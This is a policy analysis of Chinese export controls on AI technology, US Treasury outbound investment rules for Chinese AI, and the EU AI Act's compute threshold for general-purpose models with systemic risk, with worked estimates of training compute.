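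China had to use its foreign investment rules, rather than the catalogue, to block the American company Meta from buying the AI company Manus. Manus makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and the catalogue had no separate entry for agents. The company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for the magazine South Wind Window, Rong (2026) argues that this case helped push the government to write clearer rules about which AI technologies may leave the country.

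### The draft of 16 October 2026

Officials began work on the new entries in the first half of 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that from June they held closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft is much closer to light registration.

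It proposes 40 new entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Across the three fields, 14 technologies would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The AI prohibitions mostly concern sensitive data and sensitive users:

- models trained on China's "core data", the class that its 2021 data security law treats as most important to national security;
- high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work;
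- technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code.

The restricted entries rely much more on numbers. Rong sets out the main ones:

| Technology | Restricted if |
|---|---|
| Large models | Training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its capability is in the world's top ten |
| Agents that plan | They break a task into 20 or more steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the subtasks |
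| Agents that work together | At least 60 run at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85 per cent consistency |
| Agents that use tools | They can use 200 or more outside tools and choose the right one 90 per cent of the time |
| Computing clusters | The technology links, schedules or otherwise runs clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

A model of any size also becomes restricted if its developer trains it on "important data", which is less sensitive than core data, and then uses it to provide a service.

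The parameter test matters because the compute test would miss many Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model built the same way could have several trillion parameters and still stay below 10²⁶ FLOP.

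Unlike a fixed number, the top-ten test never needs updating, because a model enters or leaves the class as its rivals change. But developers can't know before training whether a model will make the top ten, and leaderboards rank models differently. A model could also need a licence in March but not in June because American companies had released better ones in between. If the final text doesn't name a ranking, officials will have considerable discretion over any model near tenth place.

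The thresholds for agents look low. If an agent completes each subtask 90 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a chain of 20 subtasks only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Rong expects the entries to cover productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. A separate entry covers agents that make very fast decisions and beat 90 per cent of people at standard games. It may cover the technology behind programs that play StarCraft II, though not the sale of the games themselves.

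The ministries also propose to restrict chip design technology, with conditions that include manufacture at 14 nanometres or below. Finished chips and other products made with a listed technology would stay outside the catalogue. BIS, by contrast, restricts the chip itself under 3A090.

### What counts as sending a model abroad

In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry said the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. It said they do not cover access through a website, an app or an API, software sold as an online service, or light versions that run on a customer's own device. Four months earlier, the US Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote use in its letter to Anthropic.

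Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. If the servers belong to the developer's own cloud service, or the risk is otherwise fairly easy to control, the developer could get an automatic licence. Exporters would still have to file, but the ministry promises that in most cases they could export as soon as they had filed. Automatic licences would also be available for open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, would need no licence.

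Much depends on whether a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 show. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. DeepSeek has published the model's complete weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu has not published its weights.

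| Way of supplying customers abroad | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ERNIE 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside | Outside |
| Light version on a customer's phone | Outside | Outside |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Outside, because the weights are public | Covered; automatic licence available |
| Copy on a Singaporean bank's servers | Outside, for the same reason | Covered; ordinary licence |
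| Release of the weights to everyone | Already done | Covered; automatic licence |
| Sale of unpublished training methods | Probably covered | Probably covered |

Baidu could therefore find it easier to publish ERNIE 5.0 worldwide than to provide it to a single bank in Singapore. The American entry for model weights, 4E091, had the same gap, but the Chinese version requires the developer to file before publishing, which would give officials a chance to object.

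The exemption for V4-Pro would not cover its successor until DeepSeek published that model too. If the successor met any of the thresholds, DeepSeek would need an ordinary licence to give a company in Dubai a private copy a month before the public release, but would not need one once the model was public.

It is still unclear from the ministry's examples whether a compressed model on a hospital's server counts as a light version on a device or as a local deployment. The ministry's statement about websites and APIs refers only to restricted models, so a developer that trained a model on core data could not safely assume that it may offer the model to foreigners through an API.

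### Registration before the rules are final

The ministries did not wait for comments before imposing one duty. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the draft has had to register first on the commerce ministry's website, and must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them. It covers exports that had begun but not finished, and arises when a company:

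- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while owning the technology.

The ministry can add other cases. The last item on the list would apply to a sale like that of Manus, at least if the technology was still in China.

Registration is less strict than licensing because the ministry has not said that it may refuse a registration. Officials learn from it who is exporting what before they set the final thresholds, and companies have little time left to rush a transfer through. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed to the immediate effect on exports already under way.

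DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered by 22 October and gone on to complete open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, so it has a strong incentive to report that the system works smoothly. But if its report is right, registration delayed the two companies by less than a week.

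Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not announced a final catalogue by early December. The 2025 revision opened for comment on 2 January and took effect on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At that pace, the AI entries would become final in late April 2027, but the 2023 revision took almost a year.

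### Why China wants the controls

The commerce ministry defends the AI entries mainly as a way to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Chinese officials by showing how much AI could speed up cyberattacks.

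This explains the prohibition on malware technology and perhaps the restriction on using AI to find software flaws, but little else. A hacker abroad could use a restricted model through its API, or download it after an open-source release that the ministry had licensed automatically. A method for making solar cells wouldn't help a hacker much, and for solar power the ministry instead cites uses in defence and space.

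The aim of protecting Chinese technology from foreign buyers explains more of the draft. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, the professor who advised ByteDance in 2020 to consider suspending its talks, said the catalogue would stop advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. The draft lets Chinese companies sell AI over the internet without limit but makes them ask permission before they transfer the means of producing it. It also covers solar manufacturing, where China leads the world. Chip design fits this aim less clearly because Chinese designers are behind Nvidia, though a government may still want to keep its best designs at home.

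The open-source exemption seems to undercut this aim, since it lets developers give away what the catalogue protects. The government evidently values the foreign customers and influence that free models bring, and a developer that publishes its weights can still keep its training methods secret.

Other observers see the draft as a move in China's contest with the United States. It came less than a month after President Xi's visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and open talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, took it as a sign that the trade truce was fragile. Rong calls a list of controlled exports a bargaining chip for talks on AI governance. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the draft as a response to Western governments' restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including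 AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

Officials were drafting the entries months before Xi's visit, so they can't have invented them for the talks that followed, though they could have timed the publication for those talks. They can also relax a restriction later by granting licences, without amending the catalogue. One line added to the catalogue gave the Chinese government a say in America's forced sale of TikTok for more than five years.

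## US limits on investment in Chinese AI

On 22 October 2026, six days after China's ministries proposed to restrict exports of AI technology, the US Treasury proposed to bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The existing rule, still in force in early December, is narrower and depends on how much compute a company used to train its models and what the models are for.

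When Congress reformed foreign investment screening in 2018, it relied on export controls to cover American deals abroad. But an American fund can help a Chinese laboratory without exporting anything on a control list. Officials worried about the money and also about what the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) calls the "intangible benefits" of American investment. For example, a well-known investor can introduce a young company to customers and engineers.

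### From executive order to statute

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14105 |
| 28 October 2024 | Treasury issues its rule |
| 2 January 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 18 December 2025 | The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act becomes law |
| 22 October 2026 | Treasury proposes a replacement rule |
| 7 December 2026 | Public comments close |
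| 13 March 2027 | Deadline for the final rule |

Biden's order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern, and left Treasury to decide which deals to prohibit and which ones investors would have to report.

The order rested on a declared national emergency, which the President had to renew every year, as President Trump did in August 2025. Any President could have revoked it. Congress gave the programme a firmer basis by including the COINS Act in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. This was well timed, because two months later the Supreme Court read the emergency powers statute narrowly in the tariff case. The COINS Act expires seven years after enactment, in December 2032, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*.

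### The AI tests in force

Treasury set out its tests in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). An investor has to check whether the Chinese company develops an AI system that meets any of them:

| Test | Treasury prohibits the deal if | The investor must notify Treasury if |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | It exceeds 10²⁵ operations | It exceeds 10²³ operations |
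| Training compute, mainly on biological sequence data | It exceeds 10²⁴ operations | It exceeds 10²³ operations |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system is designed only for this, or the company intends it | The system is designed for this among other uses |
| Cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | – | The company intends it |

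A notification is only a report. The investor files it up to 30 days after completing the deal, whereas a CFIUS filing is due 30 days before completion.

The use-based tests have no minimum compute. A program that picks out targets for a drone may need very little training, so a compute threshold alone would miss it. The compute tests cover large general-purpose models whose developers have no particular use in mind or conceal one. Britain's takeover rules have only use-based tests, so they may miss such models. Treasury added the compute thresholds in its 2024 proposal to widen the coverage of AI, according to Akin Gump's *Treasury Issues Proposed Regulations Prohibiting Certain US Investment in Chinese Technology Companies*.

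Treasury's threshold for prohibiting investment in biological models is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of its general threshold for prohibited deals but less strict than the 10²³ FLOP in Biden's 2023 order on AI. A biological model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have exceeded the order's threshold, but Americans may still invest in its developer if they notify Treasury.

### A stake in a Chinese laboratory

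If an American fund buys 10 per cent of a private Chinese laboratory that trained its most recent model, a general-purpose one, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the fund may buy the stake but must notify Treasury. The training compute is 30 times the notification threshold but less than a third of the threshold for a prohibited deal.

The result changes if the facts do:

| Changed fact | Result |
|---|---|
| The laboratory trained the model mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
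| The laboratory intends the model for the Chinese army | Prohibited |
| The laboratory intends the model to control warehouse robots | Notification, as before |
| BIS has put the laboratory on its Entity List of foreign companies it considers a threat | Prohibited |
| The laboratory has also trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited |

The rule is less clear if the larger model is still a plan. It refers to an AI system that "is trained" with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a planned model has not been trained. However, the rule defines development to include design, so Treasury could argue that a laboratory that has designed a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model and reserved the chips for it is already developing a system above the threshold. A cautious fund would ask about the laboratory's plans before signing and treat a firm plan as a reason not to invest.

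The COINS Act covers a joint venture that the American partner knows "will engage, or plans to engage" in a listed technology. If an American fund formed a joint venture with a Chinese AI laboratory, the venture's plans would therefore clearly count. If the fund bought shares in the laboratory instead, coverage would depend on what the fund knew at the time.

The legality of an investment could therefore depend on its timing. With 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the laboratory would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the 29th day of training. A fund that had bought its shares a few months earlier, before the laboratory had any plan for the model, could keep them. But it could not buy more shares or convert a note into shares, because a conversion counts as a new transaction.

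### Objections to the thresholds

Investors can't measure training compute from outside, but anyone can make a good estimate when a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the size of its training text, as DeepSeek did for V3. Some developers publish neither. A rough estimate will often be enough. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have to be too low by a factor of more than three to conceal a prohibited deal, though a much smaller error would be enough if the estimate were 9 × 10²⁴.

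Under the knowledge standard in Treasury's rule, an investor is responsible for what it knew, what it was aware was highly probable, and what it had "reason to know". Treasury considers whether the investor made a reasonable inquiry, such as questioning the company, obtaining written assurances and checking public information. A fund is therefore fairly safe if it asked sensible questions and received false answers, but not if it avoided asking. A fund that later learns the truth has 30 days to tell Treasury.

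According to the National Law Review, Treasury's rule exempts a company that customises or fine-tunes a third-party model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. A hospital adapting a model for its own doctors might qualify, but a start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model to sell to hospitals would not. The rule may cover too much here, because the original developer may have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP while the start-up's own contribution could be tiny.

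Akin Gump reports that commenters asked Treasury to narrow the robotics test, which could cover medical and consumer products, and that Treasury declined.

China hawks make the stronger objection that very capable models can fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same amount as the laboratory in the example used. Provided no other test applied, an American could have bought a private stake in the developer of one of the strongest open-weight models of its day and would only have had to file a report.

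Better algorithms have also weakened the prohibition threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train in October 2024 would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ two years later. The notification threshold, meanwhile, covers more and more small developers because computing is getting cheaper.

Treasury partly addressed the hawks' concern by choosing 10²³, the lowest of the notification thresholds it had put out for comment, which meant officials would at least hear about many of the deals they could not stop. In about 21 months they received roughly 100 notifications for AI and semiconductors together, or fewer than five a month. That is little paperwork, but the count doesn't show how many investors avoided China because of the rule or how many failed to report.

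### What Congress fixed and what it left open

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) reproduces the part of the COINS Act that deals with technologies. Congress named five fields itself:

- semiconductors and microelectronics;
- AI systems;
- quantum information technologies;
- high-performance computing and supercomputing;
- hypersonic systems.

Congress wrote no compute threshold into the Act. The Secretary of the Treasury may define the "technical parameters" of each field "as reasonably needed for national security purposes", and may add a field if it would enable the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. The Act does not give the Secretary power to remove any of the five fields, but Treasury can narrow a field a great deal through its parameters.

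To make either kind of change, the Secretary must consult five congressional committees and take public comments. The Secretary must also consult the Departments of Commerce and State when writing the regulations. Unlike export controls, these regulations are open to ordinary court review. As a result, Treasury acts more slowly than BIS, but investors get more warning of changes than exporters do.

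The Act gave Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. Strictly, the deadline applies to the notification requirement, because the Secretary "shall" require notifications but only "may" prohibit deals. Treasury could therefore have met the deadline without prohibiting any deals.

Congress also made it harder for Treasury to let the list go out of date. From June 2027, the Secretary must report at least once a year on technologies that may pose an acute threat and on any that Treasury has removed from the prohibited class. If the chair and the senior opposition member of one of the committees jointly ask about a technology, the report must give a reasoned answer, which Section 1758 did not require.

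### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury's proposal would remove the compute thresholds and the tests based on use. An American could not invest in a covered company that develops any AI or "super intelligence" system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The fund in the example could not buy its stake even if the laboratory had never trained a model above 10²² FLOP.

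Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. If so, Treasury has largely accepted the hawks' objection. Dropping the thresholds would also spare investors from estimating training compute, though they probably hoped for a different change.

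Treasury could instead have lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and promised to review it every year. That would have covered V3, but Treasury would have had to take comments on every later change, and developers could have stayed just below each new threshold. A ban on investing in any AI developer needs no updating and has no threshold to stay below, but it is too broad. Rhodium says the definition includes anything that runs on a model, from agent software to industrial robots and driverless cars. A stake in a Chinese company that makes robot lawnmowers could be prohibited even though the mowers have no military use.

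The proposal applies only to investments above $50,000 and excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). The COINS Act itself exempts securities traded on an exchange anywhere in the world. An American pension fund could therefore buy shares in a listed Chinese developer, but a venture fund could not invest in a private one. The exemption makes some sense because buying existing shares on an exchange gives the company no new money and usually no advice. But early backers may invest more readily in a developer if they expect to sell their shares to Americans later.

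For other technologies, Treasury would rely more on lists that other agencies keep. If the Chinese company appeared on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, a deal that the investor would otherwise only have to report would be prohibited. The Pentagon could therefore stop an American investment by adding the Chinese company to its list, without Treasury changing its rule.

Treasury also wants to make it harder for a company to leave the rule's scope by moving. According to Rhodium, Treasury struggled to justify its review of the American fund Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus, which moved from China to Singapore. Under the proposal, Treasury would consider where a company does most of its business, regardless of where it is formally headquartered. The rule would also cover a company whose management a Chinese person can direct. A start-up like Manus could fall under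 both governments' rules, because China's new registration requirement also applies when a company comes under foreign control.

The list of countries would also grow to include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Congress had named Venezuela too, but only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and US forces captured Maduro 16 days after the Act became law. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, does not include Venezuela in its list of countries.

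Within a year of receiving the power to add fields, Treasury proposed to prohibit investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, including companies that develop medicines, biofuels or brain-computer interfaces. Some of these have clear military uses. The connection is weaker for an ordinary medicine, and an investor could ask a court whether the medicine enables the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.

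Supporters of investment limits welcomed the proposal. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, predicted that investors would need more substantial compliance programmes. Without the thresholds, investors would no longer have to estimate FLOP, but they would have to find out whether a company develops any AI at all, as a great many did by 2026.

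Once comments close on 7 December 2026, Treasury will have 96 days to meet its deadline. In 2024 it issued a final rule 85 days after comments closed, so the timetable is tight but realistic. The new rule will not be retroactive, and Treasury did not impose an interim duty, unlike China's commerce ministry, which imposed one in October. Until the rule takes effect, the fund in the example can still buy its 10 per cent and report the purchase a month later.

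## The European Union's threshold for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in the US Treasury's investment rule. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks and guard it against theft, unless the developer can show that the presumption is wrong. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose the same duties on the developer of a model that used far less compute.

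Negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023. The Commission could change it in about five months without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so "when necessary". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, did not change the figure when they amended the Act in July 2026. By early December, the Commission had given no public sign of changing it either.

### High-impact capabilities

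The Act classifies the models of greatest concern as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Recital 111, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 would probably not meet it in 2026. It is also hard to apply, because a developer can't compare a model with its rivals before training it. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

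The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP suited the models of 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put that year's largest training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only five times the threshold. Frontier models have since been trained with more compute, but the threshold has not changed.

Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that only plays chess is excluded, however much compute its training took. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order and the Treasury's rule both cover biological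 models, and set lower thresholds for them than for other models.

### Notice and rebuttal

Suppose a developer in Lyon plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text, which would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It will usually learn this before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Under the guidelines, the developer should give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached it.

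In the same notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the developer manages them.

In late 2026 the Lyon company would have a fair case. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 3 used more than eight times the Lyon model's compute. The Commission has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced. It could therefore, in effect, raise the threshold for individual developers without amending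 anything.

This would burden developers. Each would have to prepare its own case and meet all the duties until the Commission agreed, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A developer whose case is accepted must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### What the developer must do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

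- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against attack.

These duties come on top of those that apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Developers of free open-source models are normally exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

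The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

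### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model whatever its training compute. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, tells the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took;
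- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex presumes that a model has high reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular chatbot could easily pass that number without being unusually capable. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed a way to measure reach because some risks, such as those from bias, depend on how widely people use a model rather than on whether it is at the frontier.

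A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", but the Commission decides. The duties start when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it may ask again six months after a refusal.

A designation resembles the "is informed" letter that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026. Both name a particular model and take effect without changing any general rule. But the Act requires the Commission to apply published criteria and to publish a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets. Commerce had no such criteria for Anthropic's models and never published its letter.

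The Commission also has to find out about the model. Article 52 appears to require any developer whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify it, even if the model is below the compute threshold. In its guidelines, however, the Commission interprets this duty more narrowly. Until the Commission adopts its own benchmarks, a developer has to notify it only after passing the compute threshold or substantially modifying a model already in the class. A developer that matches the best models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore does not have to notify the Commission, which has to rely on its own monitoring or on the panel.

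### What counts as training compute

The Act counts all the computing meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release. The guidelines turn this into more practical rules:

| Computing the developer must count | Computing it may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data it throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
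| Training any existing weights that it builds into the model | Training a parent model from which the new model learns by distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the engineers something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

These rules can decide whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose the Lyon company cuts its training text to 15 trillion tokens, which brings the main run down to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the company had another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

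2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the company has to notify the Commission, mostly because of text it discarded. If it published the synthetic text for anyone to download, it could exclude the computing used to generate it, and the total would fall back to 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission made this exception because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for a company that finds such data online, but less sense for the company that generated it.

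The exception for distillation matters more. A company can train a small model on the answers of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and count only the computing used to generate those answers and train the small model. The small model may still gain much of the large one's ability.

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. US export rules weight operations by bit length, so an operation on 16-bit numbers adds twice as much to total processing performance (TPP) as one on 8-bit numbers. Chips perform operations on shorter numbers faster, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers can reach 10²⁵ FLOP sooner on the same hardware.

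Estimates of training compute only need to be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and would have no reason to notify anyone.

### Modified models

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else made. In the guidelines, the Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If a Dutch company adapted the Lyon model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for hospitals, it would take on duties of its own only if it used more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the modification. The modified model would then automatically fall into the systemic risk class.

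If the Dutch company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly what DeepSeek used to train all of V3. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large for now and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

A high threshold spares thousands of small companies from filing documents about minor changes. But it depends on how much compute a modification uses, not how dangerous the modification is. The threshold is a third of the original model's compute, and someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of that. Under these rules, they would not become responsible for the resulting model.

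### Could the EU have reached DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek's V3 is a good test of the threshold, because its developers published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, but a very different answer for all 671 billion:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
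| Those used for each token | 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| All of them | 6 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 1.48 × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The two answers are a third of the threshold and six times the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should enter the total number of parameters, but the formula is only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. V3 is not dense, so the lower answer is the right one.

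The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged a third of that speed:

2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

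Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is unlikely to bring the total up to the threshold. To add the missing 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens with a model like V3, six times as many as it trained V3 on.

DeepSeek's V3 was well below the threshold, although the company reported scores close to those of leading closed models on many tests. Kumar and Manning's data put OpenAI's GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times V3's total.

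The Commission could not have designated V3 on its release in December 2024, because the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Had they applied, it would have had good grounds, since V3's size, training data and test results all suggested that it was among the most advanced models. Its reach would have been harder to show. Companies could download the weights and run them on their own servers without registering with DeepSeek, so a count of registered business users would have missed them.

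Designating V3 would probably also have covered R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it and released a month later, because the Commission treats anything a developer does to its model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

But a designation would have come too late to do much. DeepSeek published V3's weights at release, before the Commission could have studied the model and designated it, so a duty to protect the weights from theft would have been pointless. DeepSeek would still have had to assess the risks and report serious incidents, and the decision would have warned it that its next model could be designated too. Unlike designation, which requires officials to have seen the model, a compute threshold can impose duties before training begins.

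### How many models exceed the threshold

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶, according to figures from Epoch AI that Kumar and Manning cite. They then forecast the numbers up to 2028 in three steps:

1. They estimated that the world's total computing for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two sources, one giving 3.4 and the other 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
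2. They assumed that 40 per cent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that.
3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Developers have tended to concentrate their computing on the biggest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of it.

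They repeated the calculation with different assumptions, for example about how much of a year's training compute the largest model would use.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Steady growth from 30 to 165 would have produced about 50 models by May 2026 and a little over 60 by December. The public counts are too inconsistent to check the forecast properly. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put the number at more than 30 in May 2026 and described this as more than double an earlier count, which is inconsistent with 30 models a year before. If the true number was only just above 30, the forecast has been much too high so far. It seems more likely that the website used an incomplete or narrower count, since the news service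 MLex reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

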